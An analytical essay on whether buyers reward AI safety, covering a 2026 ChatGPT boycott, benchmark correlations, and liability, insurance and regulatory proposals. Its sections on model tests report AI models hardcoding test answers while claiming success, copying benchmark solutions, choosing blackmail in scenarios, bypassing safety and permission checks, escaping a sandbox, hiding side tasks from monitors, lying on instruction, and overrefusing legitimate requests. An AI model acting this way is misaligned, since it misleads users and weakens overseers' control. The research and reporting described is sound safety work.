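The boycott doesn't fit well with the view that people fail to act because they think it would be futile. No single user could cancel a Pentagon contract by deleting an app, but many deleted it anyway. They may have wanted to express disapproval or avoid feeling complicit. They could also see on social media that others were leaving, which may have encouraged them. In the Zurich and Shanghai experiments, people bought harmless products more often after discussion led them to expect others to do so too.

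The protest may also have changed the contract. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). He then announced plans to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*).

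Lost revenue probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI changed its conduct. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calculated that losing ten million users, about 1 percent of the total, would cost OpenAI roughly $10 million a month, against a revenue target of about $30 billion a year. Altman also had to face the press and his own employees, whom he planned to meet that week. The boycott therefore suggests that consumers can influence a company's conduct even when losing them hardly affects its income.

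The Pentagon, also an AI buyer, wanted fewer restrictions. It dropped a supplier that insisted on limits meant largely to protect others. Altman said the department agreed with those limits and already reflected them in law and policy, so it may have objected to a company dictating terms rather than to the limits themselves. Even so, its contract was worth about as much as 830,000 people would pay in a year for a $20-a-month subscription.

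### Whether the users stayed away

The 295 percent increase may have started from a small number. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, according to Lee. After that weekend, ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only about 2 percent below the previous week, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday. Organizers of the boycott claimed 700,000 pledges, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Even if everyone who pledged to leave did so, ChatGPT would lose fewer than one in a thousand of its weekly users.

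The table combines figures on use later in the year from International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), which cites Sensor Tower. It also includes Zou's survey.

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
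| Late February | Over 900 million weekly users | | International Business Times |
| March and April | | 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% of US adults used it in the past week | Epoch AI |
| May | Over 1.1 billion monthly users | 245 million monthly users | Tech Newsday |
| June | Main assistant of 58% of US AI users | Main assistant of 7% | Zou |
| October | | 11.7% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites | International Business Times |
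| November | 1.2 billion weekly users | | International Business Times |

ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users after February, more than Claude's estimated monthly audience in May. It might have grown faster without the boycott. Its market share fell, but that decline had begun before the Pentagon deal.

Claude grew much faster from its smaller base. Its share of visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2 percent to 11.7 percent in a year. The boycott may have introduced it to people who had never heard of it, and some of them evidently stayed. But Anthropic also released several new models that year, and usage totals don't separate people who came for the models from those who came because of the Pentagon. The Epoch AI survey doesn't settle this either, because all three waves came after the boycott began.

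The boycott doesn't seem to have lastingly convinced the public that Anthropic was the more responsible company. Zou found that in June, 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 54 percent for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini, Google's assistant. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, though, 59 percent put Claude higher. They may have come to trust it by using it, or started using it because they already trusted it.

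### Why people switched

Most people could leave ChatGPT easily. ChatGPT and Claude both have free versions, and Claude had recently added a way to import the memories that another chatbot had stored about a user. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant. Someone who replaces one free app with another of similar quality gives up a few minutes and perhaps some convenience. Like buying fair-trade coffee at the usual price, such a switch shows what people prefer but not how much they would pay for it.

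Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February had already raised Claude's daily users by 11 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. The commercials mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. They appealed to users' own interests, since people in Zou's survey would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers.

It isn't clear how much of Claude's climb to first place came before the Pentagon dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude ranked 42nd before the commercials and had stayed in the top ten since they aired. Lee writes that it rose more than 20 places between February 22 and the end of the month, which would put it outside the top twenty just before the dispute. If Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, advertising accounted for most of the climb and the boycott for only the last few places.

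Some users may have deleted the app because they feared for themselves. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance of Americans could watch them, and a chatbot may hold their most private conversations. The amendment Altman announced addressed this fear, at least for US citizens. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, would mostly threaten strangers. The uninstall figures don't show how many users acted on each concern.

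The boycott was also partly political. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT partly cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Supporters of the boycott also objected to immigration authorities using similar AI tools. People can oppose a president out of concern for others, but that concern may not extend to AI harms that don't divide voters.

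Not everyone who left OpenAI was rewarding Anthropic. In Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, one protester said she had switched to Gemini. She hadn't followed the dispute closely, but she was scared by how quickly OpenAI had gone along with the government. Gemini's US downloads rose by 9 percent as the dispute peaked, compared with the usual 2 percent, even though Google had no part in the dispute.

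Digiday observed that the public was responding to the fight it could see, not the fine print. Few people are likely to have compared the wording of the two companies' limits, which Altman said were the same. The public saw one company refuse and another accept, which was easier to judge than a safety grade and gave unhappy customers another company to switch to. Customers unhappy with the July index's grades for existential safety would have had more trouble finding a better company, because every company did badly.

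## Model tests: does safety for others come with the safety buyers want?

A carmaker can install curtain airbags to protect passengers and leave out airbags that protect pedestrians. An AI company may find it harder to protect its customers without also protecting other people, because the same training shapes how a model treats everyone. If making a model reliable for customers also makes it safer for other people, even selfish customers will pay for both.

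Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, defended this view at a WIRED event in December 2025, released as *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025). "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*.

### The case that safety sells

Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a fuller account to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. He said the company had found that its safety research also helped it build models that businesses wanted. He also thinks selling to businesses gives a company better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to rely on advertising and so have a reason to make their products addictive.

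Some customers seem to choose Claude for its safety. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that Salesforce customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. In 2025 Anthropic was also earning $3.1 billion from businesses that build on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

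But Kahn thought Claude succeeded largely because it was better at the tasks businesses care about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for one product because of the code it wrote. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers preferred Claude because they trusted it to do what they asked. Doing what customers ask is a kind of safety, but it is also part of what makes a product good. Rivals' models were much cheaper, and Kahn thought businesses might stop paying more for Claude once the gap in performance narrowed.

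Dario Amodei used to worry more about markets than he does now. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he became concerned while working at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. He asks why a company that considers a model so dangerous would release a version of it two months later. Part of his answer is that cheap open models soon copy each expensive new one, so a developer needs a direct relationship with users to stay profitable. If Thompson is right, Anthropic would find safety reasons for whatever its business needed, and its sales would be weak evidence of whether customers pay for safety.

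Motives are hard to check from outside, but researchers can test what the models do.

### Three properties called safety

Kahn writes that many business customers feel it is harder to get Claude to explain how to make a bioweapon, reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. Leaked secrets hurt the customer and hate speech embarrasses it, but a bioweapon would kill strangers. One way to test the Amodeis' view is to divide safety into three properties and ask whether a customer would notice a failure of each.

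- **Reliability** means doing what the customer asked without causing damage. A customer usually notices a failure sooner or later, because the program doesn't work or the files are gone.
- **Refusing misuse** means not helping people harm others. An honest customer never asks for such help, so they don't see the failures. They do see when the model refuses a harmless request by mistake.
- **Unobserved conduct** means behaving well in rare situations or when nobody is checking. A customer would hardly ever notice a failure, unless it damaged something of theirs.

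Buyers have an obvious reason to pay for reliability. They would pay for the other two only if those came with reliability, or if buyers learned about failures from someone else.

### Safety scores and capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea, that models become safer as they become more capable. They combined 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then ranked the models by this score and by their scores on various safety tests. A rank correlation of +1 means two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

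About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. For example, models that knew more were better at avoiding popular misconceptions. The researchers warned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called *safetywashing*. But more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and they flattered users more.

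Ren and colleagues also discuss the charge that "alignment" had come to mean business alignment, or satisfying people's preferences on tasks such as summarizing text and completing code. They distrust verbal arguments on either side, but their data give this one some support. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of whether people like a model's answers, correlated with capability at +0.79.

Those models are now obsolete, but two later studies used newer ones. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily AI agents use dangerous tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of safety, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. They later added more models for two of the safety measures.

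| Study | What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Avoiding popular misconceptions | +0.81 |
| | Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| | Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| *PropensityBench* | Not using dangerous tools | about +0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Completing customer service tasks | +0.60 |
| | Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models), +0.34 (41 models) |
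| | Not blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models), −0.16 (40 models) |

More capable models are clearly better at the customer's tasks. Whether they are also safer for others depends on the test and on which models the researchers include. The two larger samples appear more favorable to the Amodeis' view than the smaller ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

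In the fictional scenarios, Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation among models in this behavior and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. This suggests that safety for others depends heavily on each developer's choices. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, similarly concludes that safety training reduces agents' vulnerability more than general improvement would.

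Results from more recent models are mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 invented fewer facts than its predecessor, flattered users less, resisted misuse better and took fewer risky actions on its own initiative. The company's more capable Opus and Mythos models were better aligned still, as the Amodeis' view predicts. But *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found almost no link between capability and avoiding harm within the Claude and Gemini families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

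### Coding models that cheat

Cheating on tests is one fault that customers can notice. Programmers check code by running tests that compare its output with the correct answer. A coding model can pass by writing a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Developers call this *reward hacking*, because the model gets the reward without doing the task.

Anthropic gave an example in its Claude 4 *system card*, the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model. The company asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 for a program to calculate areas under curves, and deliberately made one of the four tests wrong. The model wrote a correct program, couldn't work out why it failed the faulty test, and then wrote the expected answers to all four tests into the program. It told the user that everything worked. Anyone who used the program on the curves in those tests would have got at least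 one wrong answer.

Anthropic used a set of impossible coding tasks like this one to measure how often its models cheated, with and without an instruction not to. The first three rows of the table come from that system card, published in May 2025 and later corrected. The other figures come from 2026 system cards, as reported by AllThings.How and in *Section 4a*, a reader's notes on one of those cards.

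| Model | Cheated with no instruction | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Anthropic may have changed the tasks between 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The later percentages would fit a sample of only 40 attempts, in which case Mythos Preview cheated on just three fewer attempts than Opus 4.6.

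The largest improvement came with the Claude 4 models, which cheated less and obeyed instructions not to cheat. Anthropic published the wording of its instruction so that customers could use it. Developers read system cards for such information. On a forum for the programming language Lean, Taucher (2025) recommended them to other programmers and pointed out the section on reward hacking.

Progress was slow after that. A year later, Opus 4.7 still cheated on 45 percent of the impossible tasks when nobody told it not to. Customers' complaints may have helped reduce the cheating, but they hadn't eliminated it. A customer whose model has cheated also has a reason to add an instruction against it, but no similar reason to add one that protects strangers.

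Tests by outsiders show a less steady trend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI examined how models had passed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test that uses real software projects. Some of the projects' records still contained the official solution, and models found it there. The researchers counted the share of passed tasks on which each model had cheated at least once.

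| Developer | Earlier model | Next model shown | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues caution that the models did not all run under the same conditions. Some may have had easier access to the solutions than others.

This kind of cheating can help sell a model. Companies compare coding models by their scores on such tests, and a model that copies the solution gets the same score as one that works it out. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13, so honesty seems to have lowered Fable 5.1's score. Honesty lowered OpenAI's score much less. GPT-6 Astra passed 96 tasks without cheating, only 8 fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on 71. A model that is good enough can pass tests with less cheating,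 and in that case buyers get honesty along with ability.

At least one customer investigated for itself. Luo and colleagues report that Cursor, whose coding tool relies heavily on Claude, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and found widespread copying of published solutions. But most businesses that use a coding model lack the staff and records for such an audit.

A model's cheating rate may also mislead customers who look it up. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the worst model cheated 13.9 percent of the time, but it cheated on 84 percent of one set of tasks in *SpecBench* (2026). *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less than its weaker ones, but warned that the cheating might only have moved to harder tasks. Customers give better models harder work, so they might see no improvement.

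### Helping people harm others

Customers of a coding model suffer much more when it cheats than when it helps somebody else write a virus. The safety buyers want still overlaps somewhat with safety for others. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will pay for resistance to jailbreaks, because it doesn't want the public to see the chatbot explaining how to make a bomb. But the bank has little reason to pay to stop a criminal from misusing a model through their own account, since that doesn't embarrass the bank.

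Two of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran come close to comparing the safety buyers want with the safety other people need. InjecAgent measures how well an agent resists *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. A hijacked agent can steal its owner's data, so buyers have a strong reason to want this protection. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user.

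In the published scores for 18 models, the rank correlation between resisting hidden instructions and avoiding harmful tasks is about −0.24. With so few models, that is no evidence of a link in either direction. GPT-4.1 nano was the best at resisting hidden instructions but only 13th at avoiding harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at avoiding harmful tasks but second worst at resisting hidden instructions.

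Llama may have scored well because it is small and weak, not because it behaves well. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A more capable model would succeed if it tried, so it has to refuse to be counted as safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often scored lower on safety in biology tests, and suggested that dangerous knowledge and willingness to refuse might be independent.

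Anthropic's releases show that a company can sell reliability separately from protection against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards against misuse, stricter in Fable and looser in Mythos, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them. As with the pedestrian airbag, a maker can leave these safeguards out and the rest of the product works as before. The launch of Fable 5 showed that the product works better for a legitimate biologist without them.

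Changes in the model's underlying behavior were also mixed. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task, both of which annoy customers. But it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a recent model without the same hacking abilities. It was still better behaved overall than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5, so this isn't evidence of a general decline.

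A model's obedience can harm other people. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent models to follow standing instructions to say something it knew was false, if it judged the harm to be low. Businesses write those instructions, and the people who talk to their chatbots are told the falsehoods. For example, a shop might like a chatbot that tells customers a sale ends tonight when it doesn't.

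Making a model refuse more requests can make it less useful. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor at refusing malicious requests about hacking, but also wrongly refused legitimate ones more often. Stanford HAI notes research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. Buyers notice lost accuracy and wrongful refusals, but may never notice the attacks that a safer model prevents.

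### Faults that only specialists find

Before releasing Mythos 5.1 to customers, Anthropic monitored how it behaved when employees used it. In rare cases the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses involved such behavior.

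At that rate, a business that makes 1,000 requests a month would get at most about one case a year, and would have to spot it among 12,000 responses. A developer whose model gives a billion responses could have up to 100,000 cases. So the risk to the public may be considerable even if almost no customer has a reason to complain.

A customer who did notice such a lapse might not mind. The model was trying to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Buyers want agents that finish the job without constantly asking for permission. Demand for reliable agents could therefore encourage the persistence that leads a model to bypass safety checks, unless developers also train it to respect limits. Mythos 5.1 was better at respecting limits that users had stated explicitly, and its lapses involved checks that the user may not have been thinking about.

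One of Anthropic's outside testing partners also saw Mythos 5.1 use a security flaw to read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at doing a hidden side task without being detected, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

A buyer comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 would mostly have seen a better product. Fable 5.1 did as well or better on coding tests at about half the cost per task. Meanwhile, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did this because the break-ins during its security tests had made it less certain about its models in general, not because it had found the new model to be worse. Customers couldn't have learned of this change just by using the model.

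Specialists can show buyers such faults. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranks models by capability and separately by their results on six tests of high-risk behavior (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, so customers often depend on outsiders to run them.

### What correlations can't show about incentives

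If every kind of safety did rise together across models, the reason might be that buyers were paying for all of it, or that developers cared about safety themselves. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and Dario Amodei told Kahn that at first they had no idea how the company would make money. Their concern can't have come from customers they didn't yet have. A company like that could make models that are both reliable and safe for strangers, and the two scores would be correlated even if no buyer had ever paid for strangers' safety.

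A correlation of zero wouldn't prove that buyers are indifferent, either. If buyers insisted that every model refuse to help with bioweapons, and every developer complied, all the models would get the same score. The scores then couldn't correlate with anything, even though buyers had gotten the safety they demanded.

Samples of models are also small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

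A better test of incentives would follow pairs of faults that are about equally hard to fix, one that customers notice and one that harms only outsiders. If developers consistently fixed the first kind sooner, that would suggest that they respond to customers and that safety for others doesn't automatically come with the safety buyers want. The researchers would also need to know what other pressures the developers faced, since a fault that harms the public can draw journalists and regulators long before it reduces sales. Sales data would help too. A developer could publish a poor result on danger to strangers and a poor result on reliability at different times, then compare how many customers left after each.

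## Rules, liability and ratings that could change what buyers pay for

When a fault harms only strangers, a government can make buyers pay for it by holding the developer liable. Say a risky AI system costs $20 a month and a safer one costs $25. If the risky system does $6 of damage to strangers per customer each month, and its developer has to cover that damage, the developer must charge $26 to earn the same profit. A customer who cares nothing for strangers then buys the safer system because it is cheaper.

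Courts, insurers and tax authorities can all put that $6 into the price. All of them have trouble with the largest harms.

### Liability when nobody can pay

A developer expects to pay only if victims would win in court. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil (not the Weil who studied disclosure) argues that they often wouldn't. Under American negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually ask narrow questions about this. If an SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. A developer that ran all the usual safety tests would therefore probably escape liability if somebody got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

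In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that existing law can demand more than common practice, because American courts judge companies by what is reasonable. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skips a cheap safeguard might be found liable for the same reason. Kierans and colleagues also point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by other people if the operators' security was inadequate. Under the same principle, an AI developer would have to pay when a criminal misuses a poorly protected model.

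But reasonable care may not be enough when nobody yet knows how to make a system safe. Weil therefore wants *strict liability*, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The law already applies this rule to people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite.

Even strict liability fails when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Lawyers call a company that can't pay *judgment-proof*. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates the scale with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

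If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $160 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It will turn down a $20 billion safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of eight times its cost. If the possible disaster doubled in size, the developer's expected loss would still be $10 billion. The price its customers pay would therefore reflect at most a sixteenth of the expected damage.

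Lawmakers have sometimes lowered that ceiling. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry owes after an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest that offering AI companies a similar cap could persuade them to accept strict certification. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. In the example above, a cap of $100 billion would cut the developer's expected loss to $1 billion, so certification would have to provide nearly all the safety.

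### Extra damages after a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients to test a drug with severe side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part and doesn't tell its supervisors. Patients who fall ill could sue for their injuries. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay for releasing a system that deceives people, because such a system might have caused a disaster elsewhere.

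Whether this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Call that number *n*, the cost of a catastrophe *H*, and the most a developer can pay *M*. To charge for the whole risk, courts must collect *H/n* after each near miss, which is possible only if

*H/n* ≤ *M*.

If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the $16 trillion disaster adds $16 billion in punitive damages to each near-miss case, which the developer can pay. With only ten near misses, the added damages rise to $1.6 trillion per case, and the first case bankrupts the developer. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail when near misses are this rare, and says that governments might then need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would produce very few near misses for courts to punish.

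Courts would also have to estimate how much harm an incident could have caused. When Claude models broke into three organizations during security tests in 2026, they did little lasting damage that anyone has reported. One judge might see this as a badly configured test and another as a warning of something much worse, and their estimates could differ by billions of dollars.

Large penalties might also lead companies to hide incidents. Anthropic disclosed those break-ins itself, but a company that expected to pay billions after such a disclosure might keep quiet. Extra damages would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents and heavy penalties for hiding them. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that already deal with incident reporting by developers of the most powerful models.

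Weil lists other harms that lawsuits can't reach. Nobody has the right to sue over a general spread of misinformation. If one company publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, and another rushes out a dangerous product in response, the victims can't sue the first company. Developers could also move to countries with weaker laws.

### Making rivals share the bill

If a catastrophe costs more than the company that caused it can pay, Friedman would make the other leading developers cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies that go bankrupt.

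With five developers worth $1 trillion each, the amount available for victims of the $16 trillion disaster would rise from $1 trillion to $5 trillion. The industry's expected loss from a 1 percent risk would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion, which is still less than a third of the $160 billion in expected damage. The disaster might also wipe out much of the companies' value, leaving less money for victims.

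Friedman expects much of the benefit to come from rivals watching each other. A company that may have to pay for a competitor's disaster has reason to demand audits and share its safety tools. At present it gains little from sharing them, because others can copy them for free.

One objection is that a company might take more risks if its competitors will pay for the consequences. Friedman answers that competitors would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company would save nothing by being careless. He also points out that victims already bear the part of the loss a bankrupt company can't pay. Shifting that part to competitors at least places it on somebody who can pressure the company beforehand.

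Those answers seem right, but measuring riskiness is a harder problem. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These measure a developer's size, not its care, so a company that halved its risk through better safeguards might owe the same share as before. And if all developers' costs rise together, customers have no financial reason to leave the most reckless one, so the plan depends on rival developers, rather than buyers, to press for safety.

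### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a regular bill. If a developer buys $50 billion of cover, and its insurer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full amount, a fair premium is $500 million a year. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $250 million a year to the developer if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium to match.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do more good than harm. Insurers reduce risk when they inspect their customers, charge safer ones less, make customers pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover the riskiest. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged customers to treat safety as a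 formality and hide information.

Trout concludes that insurers can do little to improve safety when a product injures the people who buy it, because customers already press for safety. Insurance could help most when a catastrophe harms other people, because buyers then put less pressure on sellers to prevent it.

Ordinary insurers are unlikely to provide this. They typically exclude catastrophic risks, and many have begun to exclude AI altogether. Trout suggests a law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, designed to encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own jointly. A single insurer couldn't lose business to a laxer rival. The law would also stop a developer from using an insurer it solely owned, since that would be self-insurance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the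 research.

The main difficulty is setting the premium. If the chance of a total loss is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the fair premium for $50 billion of cover falls from $500 million to $50 million, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to judge which is right. A mutual would have to inspect the companies that own it, and those companies might be tempted to choose the lower figure. An insurer can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. A $50 billion policy would cover about 0.3 percent of a $16 trillion disaster.

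### Why a tax on damage is not enough

A government could charge developers for harm to strangers without waiting for anyone to sue. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why this works badly when developers and regulators disagree about the danger.

In the model, one developer sells an AI system to many households. Each household will pay up to the value it gets from the system, minus the harm it expects to suffer from using it. Harm from other people's use doesn't change what a household will pay, because the household suffers that harm whether or not it buys. Fears about that harm therefore don't affect whether the developer releases the system. The model assumes that households are selfish, so this result isn't evidence that real buyers are selfish.

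In the model, developers are also more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose each user gains $100 from the system. The regulator expects each user to cause $150 of harm to others, but the developer expects $60. If the government charges for damage after it happens, the developer expects to make $40 per user and releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $50 per user. The developer may regret the release when it has to pay for the damage, but only after people have been hurt.

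If the regulator knew the developer's estimate, it could charge two and a half times the actual damage so that the developer would expect to pay $150, but a regulator can't see what a company privately believes.

A $150 tax charged in advance would stop the release, but it could distort testing. The developer could first try the system on a limited group, and an optimistic developer would expect good results to lower the tax. It might therefore test on too many people, exposing them all to the danger.

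Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead of a tax. The regulator first approves the system or orders a trial, and decides how many people will take part in the trial. After seeing the results, it allows a full release or withdraws the system. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome. Britain introduced a similar scheme for finance in 2015, which lets firms try new products on small groups of customers under supervision. Financial regulators in more than 50 places have adopted such schemes since then. Some governments have tested self-driving cars this way.

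The result assumes that a regulator can undo a trial. A company can switch off a chatbot, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and nobody can undo a pandemic. The analysis also includes only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to release a system before a competitor does. A rule about public releases would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened during developers' own tests.

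### Rules for every developer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would apply before release. Anthropic's chief executive published the essay on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
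- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine these models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
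- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

If every developer must pay for testing and evaluators, customers can no longer save money by choosing a developer that skips them. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because a single company that doesn't comply can put the public at risk. Pressure from customers has the same weakness, because even if 95 percent of them insisted on strong safeguards, one developer could still serve the other 5 percent.

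An AI company can slow down alone, but only a little before it risks losing its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

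Employees have described the same problem. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 people at leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, though they didn't ask for a pause. They know far more about the technology than customers do, and many of them presumably stand to lose money if the industry slows down.

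Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that large companies may have a different motive for wanting rules, which is to block new competitors. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge in September. He told an interviewer that fears about AI were becoming a panic, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He prefers to leave safety to these companies, though he accuses them of using the issue for political gain.

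The worry about competition is still reasonable. A $50 million set of tests would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, and half at one that brings in $100 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has argued the rules should exempt smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. That would protect a start-up that builds on existing models, but not a challenger about to catch up with Anthropic, which is the kind of company Anthropic has most reason to fear.

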